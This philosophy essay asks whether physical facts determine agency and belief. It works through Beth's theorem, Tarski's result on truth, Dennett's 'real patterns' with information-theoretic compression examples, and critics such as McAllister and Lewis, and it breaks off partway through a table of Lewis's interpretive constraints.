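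Kim replied to Fodor with the example of jade. People once thought jade was one mineral, but it turned out to be two, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tested a thousand pieces of jade, all of them jadeite, and found that they melted at a certain temperature, she would have no reason to expect the same of nephrite. "Jade" is therefore a poor term for stating laws. Kim argued that if hunger also lumps together physically unrelated states, it is no better for stating laws than jade. Fodor couldn't dismiss the list of those states as a jumble while treating hunger as a respectable scientific kind, because the two cover exactly the same cases. Kim thought we should expect separate laws and reductions for people, octopuses and Martians.

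But hunger seems different from jade. Someone who had studied only dogs could predict, with much better than chance accuracy, that a hungry octopus would go where it had found food before. Fodor insisted that such regularities hold across physically different creatures. He admitted in 1997 that he didn't know why, and suggested that he didn't expect to find out soon.

If different creatures behave alike because their inner states have similar causes and effects, their similar behavior is less mysterious than Fodor suggests. We could then describe what hungry animals have in common in the broad physical vocabulary, even though they share no kind of tissue or molecule. Kim was sympathetic to this approach. In *Kim's Functionalism*, David (1997) reports that Kim thought the only serious options were reductionism, eliminativism and dualism, and was inclined to regard functionalism, the theory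 that mental states are whatever plays certain causal roles, as the best form of reductionism. David notes that some functionalists object to being called reductionists. But using the broad vocabulary, a functionalist can agree with Fodor that no physical *material* is common to all agents and still say in physical terms what they share.

### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that seems to offer more than Kim's argument, because it guarantees a *finite* definition. The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", in which "all" and "some" range over things but not their properties.

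Suppose we have a theory of agents that mentions three physical properties, *P*, *Q* and *R*:

1. Every agent has *P*.
2. Every agent has *Q* or *R*.
3. Anything that has both *P* and *Q* is an agent.
4. Anything that has both *P* and *R* is an agent.

None of these four sentences is a definition of "agent", but together they determine which things are agents once we know which things have *P*, *Q* and *R*. Logicians say that such a theory defines the word *implicitly*. In this case an explicit definition is also easy to find, since the theory implies that a thing is an agent if and only if it has *P* and at least one of *Q* and *R*.

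Beth proved that we can always replace an implicit definition in first-order logic with an explicit one. Let *T* be a first-order theory that contains the predicate *A*, for "is an agent", and otherwise only physical terms. A *model* of *T* is any collection of things, with an interpretation of *T*'s terms, that makes every sentence of *T* true. Suppose that any two models of *T* with the same things and the same interpretation of the physical terms also agree about which things are *A*. Then there is a finite formula *φ(x)*, containing no terms except physical and logical ones, such that

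*T ⊢ ∀x (Ax ↔ φ(x))*.

The symbol ⊢ means that we can use the theory *T* to prove the statement that follows. Here, the statement is that a thing is an agent if and only if it meets the physical condition *φ*.

A short version of the proof uses a later result by the American logician William Craig. It starts with a copy of the theory, *T\**, in which a new predicate *A\** replaces *A*. Since the physical facts determine which things are *A*, *T* and *T\** together imply that every *A* is an *A\**. A proof of this uses only finitely many sentences from the two theories. Craig showed that there must then be a formula *φ*, using only the physical vocabulary the theories share, such that *T* implies that every *A* is *φ*, and *T\** implies that every *φ* is *A\**. Since *T\** differs from *T* only in using *A\** for *A*, *T* also implies that every *φ* is *A*. So *T* implies that something is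 *A* exactly when it is *φ*.

Some philosophers have used results like this to argue against functionalism. In *An Inconsistency in Functionalism* (1978), Bealer counts a view as functionalist only if it combines a positive thesis with a negative one. Bealer argues that functionalists say enough about mental states to fix which states they are, but deny that anyone can define them in physical terms. If Beth's theorem applies, these two claims are inconsistent.

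Griffin (2024), in *Is Functionalism Inconsistent?*, replies that the charge relies on an ambiguity in "definability" and doesn't apply to any view that functionalists actually hold. He adds that appeals to Beth's theorem fail in logics that aren't *compact*. A logic is compact if whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. The proof above relied on compactness to use only finitely many sentences. Logics that quantify over properties as well as things generally aren't compact. A functionalist who defines belief by saying that there is some *property* with certain causes and effects may need a logic of this kind, in which case the appeal to Beth's theorem isn't enough to refute them.

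### Determination without a finite definition

Even within first-order logic, Beth's theorem requires agreement in *every* model of the theory. A model only has to make the theory's sentences true, and need not resemble anything that could really happen.

In *Physicalism: Ontology, Determination, and Reduction* (1975), the American philosophers Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson separate determination from definition by counting only models that represent real scientific possibilities. On their account, physical facts determine the others if any two of these models that agree about the physical facts also agree about everything else. Agreement among these models doesn't imply agreement among all the models that a first-order theory allows, so we can't use Beth's theorem to infer that a definition exists.

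Truth in arithmetic is a proven case of something that facts determine but that can't be defined in terms of those facts. Arithmetic here means the counting numbers with addition and multiplication. We can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, so that "2 + 2 = 4" might be number 1,204 and "2 + 2 = 5" number 1,205. The facts about numbers settle which sentences are true, so they also settle which code numbers belong to true sentences, such as 1,204 but not 1,205.

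In the 1930s, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly these numbers. Suppose there were such a formula, *True(n)*. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, we could then construct a sentence *L*, with code number *l*, for which we can prove

*L ↔ not-True(l)*.

So *L* is true if and only if *True(l)* is false. But if the formula defines truth, *True(l)* is true if and only if *L* is true. Then *L* would be true if and only if it was not true, which is impossible, so there is no such formula.

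Beth's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because any first-order theory of arithmetic has unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). Some of these models contain the same numbers but differ in which ones count as codes of truths. The difference disappears if we look only at the ordinary numbers, as Hellman and Thompson's method allows.

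Kim's method still works for arithmetic. An infinite list beginning with 1,204 picks out the codes of true sentences, though we can't write it down. Mathematicians can also easily define arithmetical truth in the richer language of set theory. Tarski ruled out a finite definition *in the language of arithmetic*. Similarly, if agency had no definition in the narrow vocabulary of physics, it might have one in the broad vocabulary.

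The blogger's step is not a law of logic, because physical facts could decide which things are agents even if agency had no finite physical definition. But there is little reason to think that agency is like arithmetical truth in this respect. Tarski's result depends on there being infinitely many sentences, of unlimited length. Presumably only finitely many agents will ever exist, which is why Dennett was willing to grant that a finite list of physical conditions could replace each intentional term. If we count only possible creatures of limited size, and ignore differences too tiny to affect whether something is an agent, we have a much larger version of the three-fact world, where determination does guarantee a finite definition, though perhaps one too long for anyone to use.

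Someone could be a reductionist about what exists without having a definition of agency or being able to translate talk of agents into physics. *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000) quotes Hellman and Thompson's principle that basic physical objects exhaust everything concrete. It argues that physicalists about what exists are committed to reductionism about what exists, whether or not higher-level properties cause anything.

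### Could someone work out who is an agent?

Someone with a full physical account may not need a definition of agency to work out which things are agents. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is. In fact, Jones has no Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Does Smith *know* that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona?

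Most people who understand the story say he doesn't know, although his belief is true and he has a good reason for it. The story never uses the word "know", and philosophers still have no generally accepted definition of knowledge after decades of trying. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) use this case, based on one by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, to argue that we can deduce a conclusion from a description without defining the conclusion's terms in the description's terms. If anything, they say, our judgements about particular cases come first, and we use them to test proposed definitions.

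Chalmers and Jackson apply the idea to ordinary truths about things such as water and life. They claim that someone with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce these truths from four kinds of information:

- all the truths of microphysics, including its laws;
- all the truths about what conscious experiences are like;
- where and when the person is, like a "you are here" marker on a map;
- a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other information requires.

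They imagine a person with a machine that stores all the physical information, calculates how large objects are built and behave, and lets her experience how those objects would look from anywhere. If she already had the concept of water, she could find out where the water is, and she would need no further evidence to justify her answer.

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, Block and Stalnaker (1999) deny that we can deduce even facts about water from physics in this way. In one of their cases, someone who has never heard of molecules receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. They say she couldn't deduce that the water was boiling, because for all she knows the stuff she calls "water" is something else, as on Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she could deduce it if she were also given the "you are here" marker.

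In another case, the microphysical facts are the same as in our world, but there is also "ghost heat", a non-physical substance with all the same effects as the motion of molecules. Block and Stalnaker say there would then be two kinds of heat, so the microphysical facts alone can't imply that heat is molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can rule out ghost heat with the statement that there is nothing more in the world.

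Both replies succeed, but they do so by adding information to the physics. This matters little for water, since we would expect to need to know where we are. Adding all the truths about conscious experience is a much larger concession, and Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether physics implies those truths.

Block and Stalnaker's most general objection is that when we judge imaginary cases, we draw on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from our scientific culture, even when we seem to be consulting only our concepts. For example, we may apply "water" to one kind of stuff rather than several because we assume that the world is fairly simple.

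Chalmers and Jackson imagine a full description of a world that isn't simple. If we could still say what counts as water there, the assumption of simplicity couldn't be what justifies our judgement, since it would be false of that world. If the assumption helps only with worlds that really are simple, we can already learn from the full description that they are, so we don't need to assume it. Either way, they conclude, past experience may explain how we got our concepts but doesn't justify how we apply them.

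Polger objects that Chalmers and Jackson give no effective argument that such deductions are possible in principle even for ordinary facts. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that anyone making such a deduction needs principles connecting microphysical descriptions with everyday ones, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't explain where she gets them without making their claim trivial. This second objection seems more worrying for agency. If we count someone as having the concept of an agent only when she can classify every physically described case correctly, it is trivially true that people with the concept can do so.

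Chalmers and Jackson leave psychology out of their paper's main thesis, but they say in a footnote that they think truths about beliefs and desires follow from the same information. Dennett's definition of a believer makes this plausible. Suppose we taught one of Nozick's Martians what it means to predict something by treating it as rational. He could calculate what Mrs Gardner would do in any number of situations, and check whether predictions from the intentional stance came out right. He would find that they did for her, and that the lectern never did anything new for him to predict. He could do this without a physical definition of agency, but he would need the concept of a rational agent, which he wouldn't have got from physics. If aboutness comes from conscious experience, as Horgan and Tienson think, he would also need to know whether Mrs Gardner has experiences.

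Even then, he might find cases with no definite answer. Chalmers and Jackson accept that many concepts are partly indeterminate. They suggest that "rheumatism" may once have been indeterminate between a syndrome and the disease that most commonly caused it, until doctors settled on the syndrome. "Agent" may be similarly indeterminate for thermostats and chameleons. If so, the Martian would have missed no fact, and we would have to choose how to use the word.

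Chalmers and Jackson also think that we have reductively explained something only if we could in principle deduce it in this way. Block and Stalnaker disagree. They say that identities don't have explanations, so nothing explains why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens beyond the fact that there was only one man. Chalmers and Jackson reply that anyone who knew all about Clemens's life and the books he published as "Mark Twain" could work out that they were the same man. If we simply had to accept that a certain brain state is a belief about rain, that claim would play the same role in our explanations as one of the property dualist's extra laws, even if we called it an identity.

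Their reply seems right about explanation. Smart could prefer to identify sensations with brain processes because that is simpler, but simplicity wouldn't explain why a particular brain process is a belief about rain rather than about taxes. It doesn't follow that the identity is false. If Block and Stalnaker are right, a belief could be a physical state even though nobody could deduce from physics that it is a belief.

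### What "decide" can mean

The blogger's inference from "decided by physical facts" to "statable in physical terms" is therefore valid only on some readings of "decide."

| How physical facts decide agency | What follows for redescription |
|---|---|
| Laws of nature link agency to them | A physical condition coincides with agency in worlds with our laws, but agency may still be a further property. |
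| No possible difference in agency without a physical difference | Some physical condition always coincides with agency if we may combine properties without limit, but it may be an infinite list. |
| They fix agency in every model of a first-order theory | There is a finite definition in the theory's physical terms, but it may be too long to use. |
| They fix agency only in models that represent real possibilities | There may be no finite definition in those terms, though a richer vocabulary may supply one. |
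| Someone who has the concept of an agent could deduce from them what is an agent | Redescription can succeed case by case without a definition. |

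## Are beliefs patterns in physical events?

Even if a physical definition of agency exists, it may be too long for anyone to write down. Descriptions from the intentional stance are much shorter. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) treats beliefs as patterns in physical events, and he thinks this difference in length helps to show in what sense beliefs are real. Someone could know about every event and still overlook the pattern, so the intentional stance remains distinct from the physical one. But a pattern isn't an extra ingredient in the events, so property dualism doesn't follow.

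Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. Dennett answers with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. We could define this point as precisely as any centre of gravity, but nobody has a use for it. So he sets aside the general question of whether abstract objects exist, and asks why some of them deserve a place in our account of the world.

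### When is a pattern real?

Dennett prints six frames of 900 dots, each with ten rows of ninety. His program fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so that the rows form five black bars. It also adds a different amount of random noise to different frames, so the bars range from almost perfect in one frame to invisible in another.

We could send someone a frame by reporting every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. This "bit map" works for any frame. For a nearly perfect frame, we could instead say "ten black, ten white and so on, except for these dots", which takes far fewer bits. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, on which data are random if no description of them is shorter than the bit map. The data contain a real pattern if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

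Dennett doesn't calculate the savings, but a standard formula from information theory gives them. Suppose the program flips each dot with a known probability *p*. Recording which dots it flipped takes on average about 900 × *H(p)* bits, where

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*.

At 25 per cent noise, *H(p)* is about 0.811, so the record takes about 730 bits. The last column of the table adds a guess of 50 bits for describing the bars.

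| Chance of a flip | Average number of flips | Bits to record the flips | Total with the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 950 |

The bars are a real pattern in the first three cases. At 50 per cent, the flips destroy all trace of the bars, so mentioning them only makes the description longer.

These savings require a good code. If we list the flipped dots by number, each number takes about 10 bits, so 90 flips take 900 bits and we save nothing. Someone who knew only this method would wrongly conclude that a frame with 10 per cent noise contained no pattern. Dennett avoids this mistake by asking whether a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

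We often don't want an exact copy. "Bars with 25 per cent noise" is a very short description that fits two of Dennett's frames, although the noise falls in different places. Whether we notice a pattern also depends on us. We see the bars because our eyes are good at detecting edges, but if we rewrote the same data as a string of digits and letters, most people would see no pattern. After a glance, expert chess players remember a position from a real game better than novices do, but they lose much of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Other creatures might easily see patterns that we miss.

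### Two people bet on the same data

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his predictions take much more work. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones points out that his own pattern is making him just as rich, because he makes more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much money a bettor loses through errors and how much work the calculations take.

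If Jones is right 75 per cent of the time and wins or loses a dollar on each bet, he gains 50 cents per bet on average, while Brown gains 90 cents. But Jones does better if he can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one. Which pattern is more useful therefore depends on the bettor, but neither could expect to make money from a pattern that didn't exist.

### The Game of Life

The dots in a frame don't do anything, so Dennett turns to a world with its own physics, the British mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Life has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick of the clock, each cell follows one rule:

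- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

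Five cells in the right arrangement form a *glider*. After four ticks the same shape appears one cell further down and one cell to the right:

```
tick 0      tick 4
. # . .     . . . .
. . # .     . . # .
# # # .     . . . #
. . . .     . # # #
```

No cell has moved, because cells can only switch on and off. Yet anyone watching sees something move, and after eight ticks the glider occupies none of the cells it started in. People who study Life predict what gliders will do without calculating the state of any cell. They know, for example, that a configuration called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks. But these predictions fail if stray debris gets in the way, while applying the rule to every cell always gives the right answer.

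### Chess on the grid

Mathematicians have proved that one could build a universal computer in Life from parts such as gliders and eaters. It could run any chess program. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

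Suppose a configuration like this is playing chess against itself. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to each of a few trillion cells at each of a few hundred thousand ticks, or around 10¹⁸ times in all. We could also take the design stance and follow its program. Or, once we know which configurations stand for which moves, we could take the intentional stance and work out its likely move in our heads, though we might be wrong.

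The cells determine everything else in this world. If two grids have the same cells on, they contain the same gliders in the same places, and if one contains a machine that is about to move its rook, so does the other. But the rule isn't stated in terms of gliders, rooks or moves. We could easily define "glider" in terms of cells, because a glider always has one of sixteen arrangements of five cells, counting every phase and direction. Defining "moves its rook" would be far harder, because engineers could build chess machines in endlessly many ways, each with its own symbols. Even so, nobody would think the grid had to contain something besides the cells for it to be true that the machine had moved its rook.

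This makes the Game of Life a good answer to anyone who thinks a true description in terms of moves and strategies must be about something beyond the physics. It won't persuade Searle that the machine wants to win, since he thinks such descriptions of machines only reflect our own purposes.

Life may also make it look too easy to reconcile the two stances. The philosopher Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, accepts that to exist is to be a real pattern but thinks Life is misleading in several ways. It has a bottom level by design, and the cells completely determine the larger configurations, which reduce to them. Its cells don't really interact, because a hidden computer updates them. And we can identify a glider only by looking at cells, while scientists usually identify real things through several independent kinds of evidence. So Life shows that there can be real patterns in a world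 where one kind of fact settles all the others, but not that our world is like that.

### Five views about the pattern of belief

We predict one another very successfully by thinking about beliefs and desires, so there must be some order for us to exploit. Dennett compares five philosophers' views about what that order is.

Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists in the brain, in a purer form, as something like written sentences. Mistakes and distractions partly hide this pattern, much as noise hides the bars that Dennett's program prints. Dennett replies that a different process can produce the same appearance. He prints a frame in which black dots cluster around five centres, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly drops a small window onto the frame at random and makes all the dots in the window match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerge without having been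 drawn first.

Dennett and Churchland both suspect that beliefs seem sharply defined because we report complicated, continuous brain activity in separate words, which makes it look more definite than it is. Churchland expects neuroscientists to discover a pattern so much better that we will give up talking about beliefs. Dennett agrees that they could predict some of what we now treat as noise, but he thinks the extra accuracy would probably require too much work, just as Brown's system may earn less than Jones's.

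The American philosopher Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the mind of the observer. Dennett objects that this leaves no important difference between attributing beliefs and astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but people who made money from these patterns did so by selling them rather than by betting on them.

Davidson is closest to Dennett. Both think the pattern lies in how people are disposed to behave, and that two interpreters could describe it differently without either being wrong. Davidson finds this no more troubling than being able to give a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the descriptions can differ more deeply than that. He imagines that Brown and Jones have each attributed beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They agree about most things and their predictions do equally well over time, but Brown predicts she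 will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected, as Brown did when he was wrong about what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

This conclusion is hard to accept, and the frames alone don't support it. There is a fact about which dots the program flipped. If something in Ella's brain has the same role as the program, there is also a fact about what she believed, and at most one of the two interpretations is right. Dennett acknowledges that his conclusion therefore depends on Fodor being wrong about the brain. He claims only that Fodor's and Churchland's views both go beyond the evidence, not that he has refuted them.

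Dennett illustrates the causal power of such patterns with a restaurant sign. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the size of the crowd more reliably than changing the colour of its letters. To predict these effects, we need to know what people will believe when they read the sign.

### Does compression show that beliefs are real?

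Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, image, points out that Dennett's account has an objective part and a practical one. It is a mathematical fact that a description is shorter than the data, but which short description suits us best depends on our aims. He also explains how to compare descriptions. We add the length of a model to the cost of correcting its errors:

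*total length = length of the model + length of the corrections*.

His example is the string 0110111001101110. If we count one bit per error and ignore the word "repeat", the model "repeat 01" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, "repeat 01101111" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the string takes 16. He prefers the second, but "repeat 01101110", which he doesn't list, fits perfectly and takes only 8. On a larger scale, it is common to miss the shortest description, because no computer program can find it for every string. We can prove that a string has a pattern by finding a short description of it, but there may be a pattern even if we don't find one.

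The length of a description also depends on the language we use. We could invent a programming language in which a single symbol printed Dennett's noisiest frame, which would give that frame a very short description. Dennett considers giving each frame a name, and replies that a general system would need names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would be as long as the bit maps. But a general system could still give one frame a short name by making some other names slightly longer.

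Mathematicians have shown that the choice of language matters less as the amount of data grows. Let *K_U(x)* be the length of the shortest program for the data *x* in language *U*. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*,

*K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that lets *U* run programs written in *V*. Since *c* is the same for all data, it hardly matters for a lifetime of someone's behaviour, though it could easily matter for 900 dots. And whichever language we choose, fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than its bit map, because there aren't enough short descriptions to go round.

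The philosopher Tyler Millhouse raises a more serious objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). He accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But he argues that how data scientists work in practice complicates Dennett's idea that a high-level model is a compressed description of what a system does in detail, and undermines the usual reason for thinking the patterns are real.

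The Game of Life shows one way that idea can go wrong. To record the whole history of 10¹³ cells over 300,000 ticks, we would need 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. But we can recover all of it from the first state, which takes at most 10¹³ bits, and Conway's rule. This much shorter description doesn't mention gliders or chess. So if the best description is the shortest one that preserves every detail, the physical stance provides it.

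Dennett can reply that the intentional stance saves *work*, because the rule is short but has to be applied 10¹⁸ times. This seems to be the better defence of his view. It also fits what he says about Nozick's Martians, who can do any amount of calculation. They may not need to save work, but the intentional stance still takes less of it.

Short descriptions can also mislead us about how a thing works. Two programs may sort lists by different methods and always give the same results. A model of one would predict the other's results perfectly but be wrong about its intermediate steps. This is a problem for anyone who infers inner sentences from success in predicting behavior, but much less of a problem for Dennett, who thinks Mary and a robot with very different insides could have the same beliefs.

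Millhouse suggests instead judging a pattern by how hard it is to read off the physical system. With enough ingenuity, we could match the changing positions of a lectern's molecules to the moves of a famous chess game. But our key for translating molecules into moves would have to contain the whole game, so the moves would come from the key rather than the lectern. For the chess machine in Life, one fairly short key would work for every game it played. This test excludes the lectern without relying on anyone's limited ability to calculate.

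### Are all patterns real?

The philosopher McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks that Dennett can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can write any data *E* as the sum of any pattern *A* we like and whatever remains:

*E = A + R*.

Scientists often divide the same data in several ways. When oceanographers measure the height of the sea around the world, they attribute a bulge at the equator to the Earth's rotation. They attribute broad hills and valleys to variations in gravity, which make the sea some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Smaller differences come from tides, winds and currents. Some researchers study what others treat as noise. Astronomers used to ignore the traces of ozone in their records of starlight, and a later researcher used those records to find out how the ozone had changed.

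McAllister argues that both of Dennett's tests for real patterns fail. The first test is whether a pattern also appears in new data. Any pattern appears in any data if we allow enough noise, so we would have to limit the noise, and any limit would be arbitrary. The second test is whether a pattern compresses the data. How well it does so depends partly on the noise that happens to accompany it, so by changing the other causes at work, we could make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a real one. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, since something in the world must cause every part of the data.

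One limit isn't arbitrary, however. A pattern helps us predict new dots only if it does better than chance. The bars do better than chance at any noise level below 50 per cent, although we may need many more dots to make up for the 50 bits we spent describing them. At 49 per cent noise, the bars save us only about 0.0003 bits per dot, so we would need about 170,000 dots. At 50 per cent, they save us nothing, however many dots we have.

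The argument about compression is also weaker than it looks. If we arrange other causes so that the data fit the "bogus" pattern, those causes have produced the pattern, and it is no longer bogus in those data. McAllister might welcome this, since he thinks that every pattern has some cause. But he uses "pattern" for any part of the data that we choose to subtract, while Dennett uses it for something that makes the data easier to describe. In McAllister's sense, "beliefs are real patterns" would be true but uninteresting, because the lectern's wish to stay at the centre of the world would be a real pattern too.

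Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross proposed a stricter test. Roughly, a pattern is real only if it supports predictions and no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern with less computation. McAllister objects that this test allows only one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect just one. The oceanographers' work suggests he is right.

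### Why do the predictions succeed?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, has pointed out that predictive success needs an explanation. Suppose we call an AI system an agent because the intentional stance has reliably predicted its behaviour in the situations we have observed. We still need to explain why the stance should also succeed in very different situations. Saying that the system is an agent doesn't explain this, because it only repeats that the predictions succeed.

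We could define agents so that a thing counts as one only if the intentional stance would also predict its behavior in new situations. But then we would need another way to find out whether it is an agent. Likewise, we can see the bars inside a frame, but only someone who knows about the program that printed them has good reason to expect them to continue past its edges.

Dennett offers such an explanation for living things. An engineer would build certain rules of thought into a system because they are good rules, and evolution and learning tend to arrive at them for the same reason. The rules need not be written in the brain, just as the principles of aerodynamics need not be written in a bird's wing. This explains in outline why we can predict animals we have never met. But it appeals to their history and design, so anyone who relies on it is relying on more than the pattern. Dennett can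 say that being a believer *consists* in fitting the pattern, but to know that something will keep fitting it, we usually need to know how it works or where it came from.

### Does physics supply only necessary conditions?

The physicist Peter beim Graben begins with an experiment that seems well suited to the intentional stance. A. Snezhko and I. S. Aranson put tiny nickel spheres on the surface of water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, which then formed snake-like structures. When a plastic bead stuck to one end of a snake, the snake swam around picking up loose spheres, growing and swimming faster as it did so. Observers found it hard not to call the snake hungry, although physicists can explain its behaviour completely.

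*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes several ways a lower level of description can relate to a higher one. In strong reduction, the lower level gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for the higher. In supervenience, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because of multiple realization. In *contextual emergence*, they are necessary but not sufficient, and the remaining conditions come from a context that an observer chooses and that makes the higher-level description stable. In beim Graben's example, we can't derive temperature from the motions of particles until we add the idea of thermal equilibrium, which isn't part of the theory of those motions.

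He applies this to intentional description. An intentional system must be a physical system that is not in equilibrium, which rules out the lectern and a pendulum that swings for ever. It must also form organised structures and use up energy. A system that meets these conditions is intentional if it also takes the most efficient available route for using up the energy it receives, which he compares to acting rationally. To be a true believer, it must still count as an intentional system when observers change places. If Anna predicts Ben by attributing beliefs to him, Ben must be able to predict Anna in the same way, and each must be able to predict themselves in that way too.

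These conditions don't fit believers very well. A mouse that avoids a cat doesn't predict anyone's behavior, including its own, by attributing beliefs, so beim Graben would have to deny that it has beliefs. And many physical systems use up energy efficiently without giving us reason to attribute beliefs to them. Bennett would say that one simple mechanism covers everything they do.

It is also misleading to call the physical conditions insufficient. The snakes appear only if the water is shallow and the magnetic field has the right frequency, but these are physical facts too. If we include them, the physical facts seem enough to determine what the snakes do and how well we can predict it. But physics doesn't give us a reason to ignore the position of each sphere and pay attention to the snake. So contextual emergence is more plausible as a claim about descriptions than as a claim that facts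 about agents could vary while all the physical facts stayed the same.

### Grouping physical states

List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science*, describe levels more simply. They start with the set *X* of all the complete physical states that a system could be in, and divide it into groups. Each group counts as one higher-level state. "Frozen", for instance, covers a huge number of arrangements of water molecules. A function *σ* takes each physical state to its group, so if *h(t)* is the physical state at time *t*, the higher-level state at that time is

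*σ(h(t))*.

Because *σ* assigns only one higher-level state to each physical state, the physical states determine the higher-level ones. But an outcome can look open at the higher level even when the physical laws have no exceptions. Suppose that physical state *a* always leads to *c*, and *b* always leads to *d*. If we group *a* and *b* together as *G* but keep *c* and *d* separate, then *G* is sometimes followed by *c* and sometimes by *d*.

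People may be like this. Many different physical states could count as a woman believing it will rain and wanting to stay dry. Nearly all of these states lead to her taking her umbrella, but a few lead to her forgetting it. We would then expect generalisations about belief to need the word "usually", even if physics never does. List and Pivato say that the same approach can explain how an agent could have done otherwise even though physics allowed only one outcome. They also suggest that a system may have symmetries at the level of agents that it lacks at the physical level. This might explain why regularities about beliefs are real patterns and don't merely reflect our ignorance of the physical details.

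The mathematics doesn't determine which groups to form. Even the imaginary world with three physical facts allows 4,140 groupings of its eight states. Most are useless, so we need a way to pick out the few worth using. Dennett's criterion favours groups that let us predict a great deal with little work. This complements their account of how the same physical states can support a higher-level description, because it gives us a reason to care about one such description and not another.

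### Which vocabulary describes a pattern?

We can describe patterns in the broad physical vocabulary, which includes mathematics, but not in the narrow one, because physics has no term for a glider or for a description shorter than a bit map. For example, we can describe what a glider does without attributing any desire to it: "The same shape appears every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal."

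Beliefs are harder to redescribe in physical terms. We can say in the broad vocabulary that there is some brief way of predicting what Mrs Gardner will do. But the brief description uses intentional terms: she *expects* her husband and his boss and *wants* some wine. So Dennett has explained without such terms why a description like this is worth having, but he hasn't replaced it with a physical one.

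To do that, we would have to say which patterns are patterns of belief and desire, since bars, tides and gliders also make data easier to describe. Dennett answers that they are the patterns we find by assuming that a thing is rational. For this to count as a description in the broad vocabulary, we would need a mathematical account of rational behaviour that doesn't mention beliefs, and perhaps a way to measure whether we predict a thing better by treating it as an agent or as a mere device.

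## Can a mathematical test tell agents from other systems?

Decision theorists represent beliefs by probabilities and desires by numbers called utilities, and say that a rational person takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain. Getting wet would lower her utility by 10 units, and carrying an umbrella would lower it by 2. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, so she does better to take it. This calculation doesn't explain what makes 30 per cent *her* probability of rain. To explain that, we need a rule that derives probabilities and utilities from physical facts about the woman, but assigns none to a lectern.

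### Lewis's problem about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. This includes the masses and charges of his particles, the fields around them, his physical history, and facts about what causes what and what would have happened in other circumstances. None of this mentions what Karl thinks or means. The problem is to work out from it what he believes and wants, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine these things, not how we could discover them.

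He proposed six constraints on the answer:

| Constraint | What it requires | Intentional notions it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would if we had lived his life | Our own ways of forming beliefs and our own values |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires make sense of his movements | None, if we state the standard of rational choice mathematically |
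| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to keep to a convention of saying what is true in their language | Convention, which Lewis explains by what people believe and want |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from fairly simple rules | None |
| Manifestation | His beliefs, put in his own language, ordinarily show in what he is disposed to say | None, if we can describe the speech as sounds |
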